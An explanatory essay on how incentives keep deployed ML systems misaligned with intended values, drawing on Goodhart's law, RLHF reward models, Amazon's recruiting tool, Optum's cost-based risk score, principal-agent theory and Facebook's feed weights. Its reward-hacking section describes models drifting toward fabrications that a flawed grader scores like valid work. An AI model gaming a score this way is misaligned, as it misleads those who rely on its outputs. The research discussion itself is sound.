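# How incentives sustain the gap between deployed machine learning systems and intended values

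## What it means for a deployed system to diverge from intended values

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use such systems to rank news and videos, score job applicants, direct police patrols and answer questions in conversation. Somebody intended each system to do something worthwhile, but some do something different in use, and keep doing it after people inside the organisation have noticed.

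Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) criticizes the field for often treating alignment as a matter of better engineering or of finding the correct values. LaCroix would rather treat it as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. This approach suits deployed systems because the people who could change them stand to gain or lose by doing so.

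*Intended values* are what somebody wants a system to serve, and the phrase means little unless the writer says whose values they are. *Divergence* is a lasting difference between those values and what a deployed system in effect pursues. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the system and decides whether to change it.

### From a goal to a score

Developers cannot train a model directly on an aim such as "find good engineers" or "be helpful", because training needs a number. A developer therefore picks a quantity that a machine can record and that tends to go along with the aim (a *proxy*), and gathers data on it. A training algorithm runs the model on examples, computes the score, and shifts the model's internal settings slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After many such steps, the model scores well. The procedure never checks the aim itself, and LaCroix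 points out that the model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task behind it.

LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. No one can record future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which reflect where police have patrolled more than where crime has occurred. Heavily policed districts show more arrests, so the software predicts more crime there and the police send more patrols. Those patrols make more arrests, and the next batch of training data seems to confirm the forecast.

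Chat assistants get their scores in more elaborate ways, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to maximise

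average predicted approval − β × (distance from the original model),

where β sets how firmly the training holds the assistant near its starting point. An AI judge can replace the people, which makes the method easier to scale, but the score then inherits the judge's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, developers can use an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Such a check is objective but narrow, since it covers the final answer and ignores how the model got there.

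An operator that buys its model from someone else still chooses a score whenever it decides which version of a product to keep. It often decides by running an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results on a score such as sales, complaints, minutes of viewing, or the share of people who come back the next week. Repeating this for a few years will optimize the product for that score, much as a training algorithm would.

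A system can score well and still produce bad results. Each answer has a true quality, G, as judged by whoever wanted the system, and a score, P. Wang and colleagues call the difference, G − P, the proxy gap. The gap does harm when a worse answer scores as high as a better one, or higher. For example, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a complete fabrication the same score. If the fabrication is easier to produce, training will drift toward it. A gap that was the same for every answer would do no harm, because the best answer would still get the highest score.

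The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the score further stops improving the true value, from a strong form, in which raising it further reduces the true value. Suppose that the score equals the true value plus an error. If very large errors are much rarer than very good outputs, the highest-scoring outputs are still mostly good. As very large errors become more common, more of the highest-scoring outputs are there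 because of error. A proxy that worked under light optimization may therefore fail, unchanged, when it is optimized harder.

### Whose values

At least four parties may have intentions for the same system. The developer builds and trains it, and the operator deploys it. Users interact with it directly. The public is everyone else it affects, such as a job applicant screened by software they never see. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

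These parties can want different things without anyone behaving badly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what the AI company Anthropic wants from its model Claude, gives the example of an airline that instructs its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. A passenger might well want to know about the weather, but the airline presumably does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Anthropic wants Claude to follow the instruction and tell the passenger that it cannot discuss the subject. This conflict is mild, and the airline's reason is defensible. Askell and colleagues also warn that products built for engagement (clicks, comments, viewing time and other recorded activity) can fail their users' long-term interests, a conflict that concerns the main purpose of the product.

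A claim that a system is misaligned is incomplete unless it specifies whose values the system diverges from. A feed that keeps people scrolling past midnight may serve its operator well. A chatbot that writes a thousand fake restaurant reviews serves its user but harms the public. LaCroix expects the most consequential failures when the people a system affects are not those who build it, run it or profit from it.

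Some AI companies now write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries under the new text and trains models to respect them. Operators, the firms that build products on OpenAI's models and that it calls developers, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the scope that remains.

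An earlier account, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), mentions a commitment that bears directly on incentives: the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. A public target, OpenAI argues, helps people tell whether a given behaviour is a bug or a feature. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully match the target, and it gives four reasons:

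1. Training may lag behind revisions of the document.
2. Training can teach unwanted behaviour by accident.
3. No training covers every situation that real use throws up.
4. A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

All four reasons are plausible, but they concern technique or timing. They explain how a gap opens, not why anyone would leave it open after finding it. When training has taught the wrong behaviour, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and works to adjust either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec closes the gap for the developer, but it doesn't help a user who preferred the original intention.

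### A mistake that the operator corrected

Operators do fix or scrap systems once they see what has gone wrong. Amazon's recruiting tool is a well-known case. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on the accounts of five people who knew the project.

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data covered ten years of applications, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited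 the programs to neutralise those terms, but the models could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The tool was therefore at most half deployed, which must have made it easier to drop. It also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources called its results almost random. Because the tool failed Amazon as well as the women who applied, we cannot tell from this case whether unfairness to applicants would have been enough for Amazon to drop it.

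### Why a known divergence can last

If the same tool had reliably found excellent engineers, nearly all of them men, Amazon would have had a reason to keep it. The women it passed over would have had a reason to object, but they might never have learned that it existed. Critics of automated hiring raised this difficulty with Dastin.

Writers on management and economics described parts of this problem long before machine learning became common. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases in which organisations reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. In Kerr's account, the professors respond sensibly to these rewards, and the folly lies with whoever set them. Economists later formalised a related worry in the multitask model, in which tying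 pay closely to the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed that this practice is folly. They argued that modern organisations frequently need to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do it. By the same reasoning, the operator of a deployed system who rewards A may not have made a mistake. The operator may want A, and hope for B only as long as B requires no sacrifice.

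In economics, a *principal-agent problem* can arise when a principal asks an agent to act on her behalf, because the agent's aims may differ from hers and she cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent, though unlike an employee, who arrives with interests of his own, a program has only the objective its developers gave it. A second relationship, in which the agent is the operator, an organisation with revenue to protect, matters at least as much in explaining why a divergence lasts. Users and the public depend on the operator to run the system decently, but they can rarely see what the system optimises.

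An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Factory smoke is the textbook example. A screening tool that wrongly rejects good applicants also creates an externality, at least as long as the employer fills its vacancies anyway.

Put together, these ideas suggest four conditions for correcting a divergence:

1. Someone detects the gap.
2. Someone loses by it.
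3. Someone has the authority to act.
4. Acting is affordable.

It matters whether the same party meets all four conditions. Amazon found the bias itself, had no use for a tool that recommended unqualified people, had executives who could end the project, and in ending it gave up an experiment that employed about a dozen people. In the imagined version, the applicants are harmed, the engineers detect the bias, and the executives have the authority to act, but ending the project would cost more because the tool now pays for itself. Someone still meets every condition except perhaps the last, but the only people harmed, the applicants, can't end the project.

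### A rule for keeping or changing the objective

A simple rule captures much of this. It is a simplification, and a crude one: an operator keeps its objective when the gain from keeping it exceeds the cost of the harm that returns to the operator. In symbols, it keeps the objective when

B > p × H,

where B is the operator's gain compared with the best alternative objective, H is the harm to other people in money, and p is the chance that the operator will have to pay for that harm.

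Suppose an operator gains $100 million by keeping a system's objective, the system does $300 million of harm to others, and the operator has a 10% chance of having to pay for that harm. The expected bill is $30 million, so the operator keeps the objective and expects to come out $70 million ahead. Everyone taken together is $200 million worse off, whether or not the operator pays, because a payment to the injured only moves money between them. The operator may know all three figures exactly and still keep the system as it is.

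In the same example, any one of three changes would change the decision. If the chance of paying stayed at 10%, the bill would have to exceed $1 billion, more than three times the harm. If the bill stayed equal to the actual harm, the chance of paying would have to rise above one in three. If the penalty stayed the same, someone would have to find an alternative objective that earns nearly as much, so that the gain from keeping the old one falls below $30 million.

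Real operators depart from the rule in both directions. Some managers will not run a harmful product however profitable it is, and some harms hurt the operator without a court case, as when users leave or good engineers resign. In the other direction, retraining and testing a replacement costs money, which favors keeping the existing system. The gain also tends to arrive this quarter, while any bill for the harm may arrive years later and come out of a different manager's budget. The operator can also lower p by never measuring the harm, which leaves less evidence for anyone who might later try to make it pay.

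## How a convenient measure replaces the intended goal

When developers optimise the wrong thing, it is usually the unintended result of a series of substitutions, each of which makes the work possible or cheaper. The best-documented example comes from American health care.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are few, and health systems use software to decide who should have them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study had access to the scores, the data behind them and the outcome that the manufacturer had trained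 the software to predict, which outside researchers almost never get.

### From who would benefit to who will cost most

The programmes are supposed to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care. No record contains the size of that benefit, because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, so the task becomes predicting next year's need for care.

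Medical need has no agreed unit. A developer could count chronic conditions, hospital stays or abnormal test results, and would have to defend its choice. Insurance claims already record the dollar amount of a patient's treatment, so using spending requires no new labelling. To measure illness, somebody would have to link those claims to medical records and decide which conditions count. The manufacturer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

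Buyers also tracked spending. Care programmes are partly meant to reduce costs, and the patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which the provider typically bears some of the cost of care. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a vendor that had trained its tool to predict illness would probably have done worse. Cost forecasts are useful to other departments as well. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* used such algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including actuarial work and marketing.

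### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the year ahead. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

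At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

As a forecast of spending, though, the software was close to fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year, so spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Claims data don't distinguish patients who went without needed care from those who were healthy,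 so a more accurate forecast of spending would only have reproduced the shortfall more exactly.

Doctors could have corrected for this but mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

To gauge the size of the problem, the researchers ran another simulation. They swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which nobody knows when the software computes the score.

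A more practical test kept the same data and method but changed the *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what the 3% of patients each model ranked highest accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
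|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer that wants to find its most expensive patients does worse by predicting illness instead of total costs, because the top group's share of all costs falls by about a quarter. But a care programme cannot save most of that money. It works mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, which are the avoidable costs in the table, and the illness model finds those almost as well as the total-cost model does. The model that predicts avoidable costs directly does better than either, and it also selects more Black patients than the total-cost model. A programme may not prevent the avoidable costs that a model finds, but total spending looks like a poor label even for a buyer that cares only about saving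 money. Convenience and industry habit explain its continued use better than profit does.

This may be why the manufacturer cooperated. It repeated the analysis on its own data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began working without pay to help the company develop a better predictor for a future version.

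### After the study

Press reports identified the manufacturer, which the study did not name, as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to the company about the product, Impact Pro. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that they called the discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that they wanted Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

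Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. The enrolment figures weaken this argument, because doctors had other information about their patients but barely changed the result. It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether customers ever received the corrected label.

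The effect on research is easier to trace. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers offered other organisations free help in removing bias from their algorithms. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether a model's prediction target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need, and uses this case as the example. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study the choice of inputs, which also matters when the label is biased. Milliman, which supplies other risk models, deliberately leaves prior cost out of their inputs so that overuse of services caused by poor care does not inflate a patient's score.

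Checking a label does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and found that this was enough to identify the least biased one.

### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

Changing the label worked because the hospital's records already included illness, the neglected quantity. Often nobody has recorded the neglected quantity. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models that case. One of its main examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

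Suppose that a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into creative thinking. The school can measure only the first, through a test result x that equals t₁ plus some random error. It pays

pay = s + b × x,

where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. In the simplest version of the model, an hour of either kind of teaching is equally tiring, so the teacher's personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

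Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for salary alone and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Without a bonus, the teacher will follow the school's wishes, perhaps spending 20 hours on test practice and 20 on creative work. If the school adds a small bonus for test results, the teacher can earn a little more with no extra effort by moving hours from creative work to test practice, so all 40 hours go to test practice. The teacher may even work longer, but only on test practice. If pupils badly need some creative teaching, the school is now paying more for a worse education and would do best to offer no bonus, even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

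Usually one task does not crowd out another so completely. When the measurement is accurate, the general rule for the best bonus rate is

b = V₁ − k × V₂,

where V₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, V₂ is the value of a little more on creative thinking, and k is the amount of creative effort the teacher gives up for each extra unit spent on basic skills. With V₁ = 10 and V₂ = 8, a teacher who gives up half a unit should get a bonus rate of 6. At k = 1.25 the best rate falls to zero, and beyond that it is negative, so the school would do better to penalise high scores if it could. If teaching one thing makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the bonus should be higher than 10. An inaccurate test calls for a weaker bonus still.

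Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when output is easy to count. Fast-food chains, for example, pay the managers of company-owned restaurants little or nothing for higher sales. Franchisees running nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90% of their added sales, but they also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it. This pattern fits the model, though it does not rule out other explanations.

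*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the model to software. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows is much harder. The developer may therefore have to reward quick arrival less than it could, so that a weak and unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect.

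The comparison is imperfect because the teacher does some creative teaching without a bonus, while training moves a model only in directions that improve its score. A developer therefore can't remove the score the way a school can set the bonus to zero, because training requires one. It can only optimise less hard or find a way to measure more of what it wants.

### The terms a contract leaves out

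Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward signal to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write one. The parties cannot foresee everything, working out and drafting more terms costs money, and some facts cannot be proved to a court. Sometimes the parties also prefer to settle a question later, when they know more.

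Each of these reasons has a counterpart in machine learning. Designers overlook side effects, save on engineering, want things that no known method can train for, or plan to revise the reward after release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Human contracts work despite being incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid per box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or at least feel embarrassed.

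A blanket instruction to disturb as little as possible would not replace this kind of judgement. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, the vase does not matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients.

An operator that saves on design work and plans to revise the reward later is making a business decision, as are two firms that leave a gap in a contract. Either firm can insist on reopening the contract, but the people affected by a gap in a deployed system's objective usually have no such right, and the operator decides whether to revise it.

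Economists' standard remedy for incomplete contracts is to give ownership to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most, so that this party bears the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A system that tags photographs on a social network could also earn rewards for the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures. Such rewards would reflect far more of what matters to the operator, which would narrow the gap with the operator's values. They would still omit harms that don't affect the operator, so the gap with the public's values could remain as wide as before.

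### When a better score means a worse result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how much damage an incomplete objective can do, and illustrates it with a content feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the feed's true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the score.

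Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with high diversity and well-being, and the system then raises the score as far as it can.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation benefits everyone at first, because revenue started so low that some extra was worth having. After the second row, the true value falls, and it ends below where it began. The last step raises the score by about 0.1 but lowers the true value by nearly 2. A team that watched only the score would see improvement at every step.

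The damage here is limited because none of the quantities can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor the true value eventually drops below any level one cares to name, whichever quantities the designer leaves out and whatever algorithm does the optimising. The proof needs several conditions:

- More of every quantity is better, but each uses up limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
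- The score omits at least one quantity and never changes, and the system pushes it as high as it will go.
- Piling up one quantity cannot make up for endless losses in another. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
- At least one omitted quantity can become very bad indeed.

Real feeds do not meet all of these conditions, because no company optimises forever and diversity can fall only so far. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. But the pattern in the table, a gain followed by a loss, requires only a trade-off and a score that ignores one side of it.

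Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted quantity constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain, but this requires protecting a long list of things that nobody has fully written down. The second is to keep revising the score so that it always includes whatever people would currently most like more of. They prove that this works if the system changes things slowly compared with the revisions and never sacrifices one quantity without gaining in another. If the system can be wasteful, the only way to guarantee safety is to switch it off at once. Other researchers would limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in that line of work.

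In the model, the person who revises the score also suffers when it is wrong, so that person would stop at the second row of the table. An operator funded by advertising can also revise the score, but it has a reason not to and may continue to the third row, because its revenue rises from 5 to 7 between the two rows.

A score can also fail because of something it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a large reward for reaching a goal and a small one for a step on the way. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal must then wait a very long time before it can earn the large reward again. An agent that stays at the intermediate step collects the small reward continuously and earns more on average. The policy with the highest score therefore never reaches the goal, even when the reward for the step is only slightly too large. A hospital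 score that gave credit for appointments as well as recovery could fail in the same way.

### An incentive inside training

In all these cases the score differed from the goal. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training can go wrong even when the score matches the goal exactly.

Their leading example is software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm is an inconvenience, while a missed case may kill the patient. Suppose that doctors consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The common practice is to build this ratio into the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. The alternative is to train the model with an ordinary loss that ignores the doctors' priorities, and apply the ratio to its predictions afterwards. With only two possible diagnoses, if the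 model gives a probability q of pneumonia, the adjusted figure is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A probability of 1% becomes 50%, 5% becomes 84%, 50% becomes 99%, and 90% becomes 99.9%.

These numbers also show why applying the ratio during training can be a mistake. Under the weighted loss, the best answer for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 99%, and for a patient with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. These answers are so close that learning to tell the two patients apart barely improves the model's loss. Autor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between choosing and learning. The weights give the model the right incentive to choose cautiously based on what it has learned, but over most of the range they weaken its incentive to learn more.

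They tested both methods on two standard tasks, with five training runs for each variant. In the first, a deep neural network diagnosed chest X-rays. In the second, a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, classified small photographs from the CIFAR collections, and they gave extra weight to the hardest categories, cats and maple trees. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which the weighted training was designed to minimise.

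Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every variant. The loss fell from 0.805 to 0.749 for pneumonia, an improvement of about 7%, and improved by 27% for cats and 15% for maple trees. The effect on final decisions was smaller. Pneumonia detection improved from 0.292 to 0.309 on a measure of how useful the classifications were, while two of the other chest conditions showed no average change.

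The results do not mean that developers should ignore human priorities, because ordinary training did worse on the weighted loss than weighted training when its predictions were not adjusted afterwards. Under the theory, weighted training could also be the better method where the early learning is very easy. The experiments cover only classification, not systems that act over many steps.

"Incentive" is used here as a technical term for how much the loss falls when the model learns something. Engineers weight the loss because that seems the most faithful way to carry out the doctors' wishes. The hospital, the doctors and the patients would all gain from the other method, which takes one line of arithmetic. Nobody makes money from the mistake, so an operator that learns of it has no commercial reason to leave it alone.

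However, adjusting a model's predictions afterwards cannot correct for a badly chosen label. If Optum had multiplied every spending forecast by 99, its patients' ranking would not have changed, and the same sick people would have fallen below the cutoff.

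## How advertising revenue keeps feeds optimised for engagement

Optum's customers would have lost little if the company had replaced its label. Social media feeds are harder to fix because engagement, the proxy that falls short of what users want, also brings in most of the platforms' income. A feed is the personalised list of posts or videos that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023).

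### How a feed puts posts in order

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day, of which each user read only a few hundred. Large platforms therefore use software to narrow the choice in stages. The software removes clearly illegal material, gathers a set of candidate posts, scores each one, and shows the highest-scoring posts first, with adverts in between.

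To compute the score, machine learning models use past behaviour to estimate how likely this person is to take each of several actions, such as liking the post or commenting on it. The software then adds up the estimates:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of a user action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite leaked TikTok documents containing a formula of this kind that also included expected viewing time. Twitter published its weights for ten actions. The probabilities come from data, but employees usually choose the weights, guided by A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

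The choice matters. Suppose a user's feed has two candidate posts: a photo of a friend's new baby, which she has a 30% chance of liking and a 1% chance of commenting on, and an attack on a politician, which she has a 5% chance of liking and a 4% chance of commenting on.

| Weights | Baby photo | Political attack | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, comment 5 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | Baby photo |
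| Like 1, comment 30 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 | Political attack |

Both rows use the same user and posts. The formula also scores a furious comment the same as a kind one, unless someone designs it to distinguish them.

### From viewing time to revenue

A platform that lives on advertising earns, roughly,

revenue = users × minutes per user × adverts per minute × price per advert.

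A hypothetical platform with 100 million users, each spending 30 minutes a day on it and seeing one advert a minute, would earn $30 million a day if advertisers paid one cent per advert shown. A ranking change that cut viewing time by 2% would cost the platform $600,000 a day, or about $219 million a year, unless it showed more adverts or charged more for them. The real figures are larger. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) puts Facebook's 2020 revenue at $86 billion, nearly all of it from selling its users' attention to advertisers.

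More engagement does not always bring in more money straight away. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a test from February 2018, in which a Facebook researcher all but switched off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Their engagement dropped sharply and they hid 50% more posts, yet Facebook made more money from them, apparently because they scrolled past more adverts. Facebook kept ranking anyway, so if revenue explains that choice, it must be future revenue, which the company expects to earn because engaged users keep coming back.

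### Changing what counts as engagement

Platforms do revise their scores. In 2012 YouTube's recommendations, which had favoured videos that attracted many clicks, began to favour videos that people kept watching. Misleading titles could attract clicks but could not easily keep people watching for ten minutes. *Choosing the Right Weights* mentions that YouTube also shifted away from views and towards likes and dislikes, in another attempt to curb clickbait. Viewing time is better evidence than a click that a video was worth opening, although people can watch something for an hour and regret it. It also leaves more room for adverts, so YouTube had a commercial reason to adopt the better proxy.

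Facebook made its best-known revision in January 2018, when the head of its News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the ranking would prioritise posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

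Leaked internal documents, on which Hagey and Horwitz reported for the *Wall Street Journal*, show that another motive was staff's fear that users might eventually stop using Facebook. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff never fully worked out why.

Facebook's answer was a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which measured success and guided the ranking. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported the details for CNN from the same collection of documents:

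- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, earned 5.
- A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments.

Metz reports that an RSVP to an event earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. On these numbers, a five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, the same as nine likes at full value.

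Facebook used research to set the weights. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than how. It also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. So the weights partly reflected what users valued and partly what would get them to post. The team had little more than a month to decide on them. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys did not seem to cover the content of the posts.

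The change worked commercially. According to Hagey and Horwitz, by August 2018 time on the platform had fallen as predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily Facebook users had mostly improved. Metz cites a later internal note that credits the change with increases in revenue and in time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts may be measuring time differently, but they agree about daily users.

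### The warnings and the response

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's own surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading furthest and that staff felt pressure to make more of it. Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost some. But an internal Facebook memo that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The memo concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to match the company's mission.

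In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The team blamed Facebook's new ranking, though a party has reasons to blame someone else for its tone. The researchers also heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The company could change the formula quickly when it wanted to. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

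Changes meant to reduce harm moved more slowly. Data scientists traced part of the harm to a component called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. Tests showed that reducing this component for posts about health and civic affairs limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but with a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

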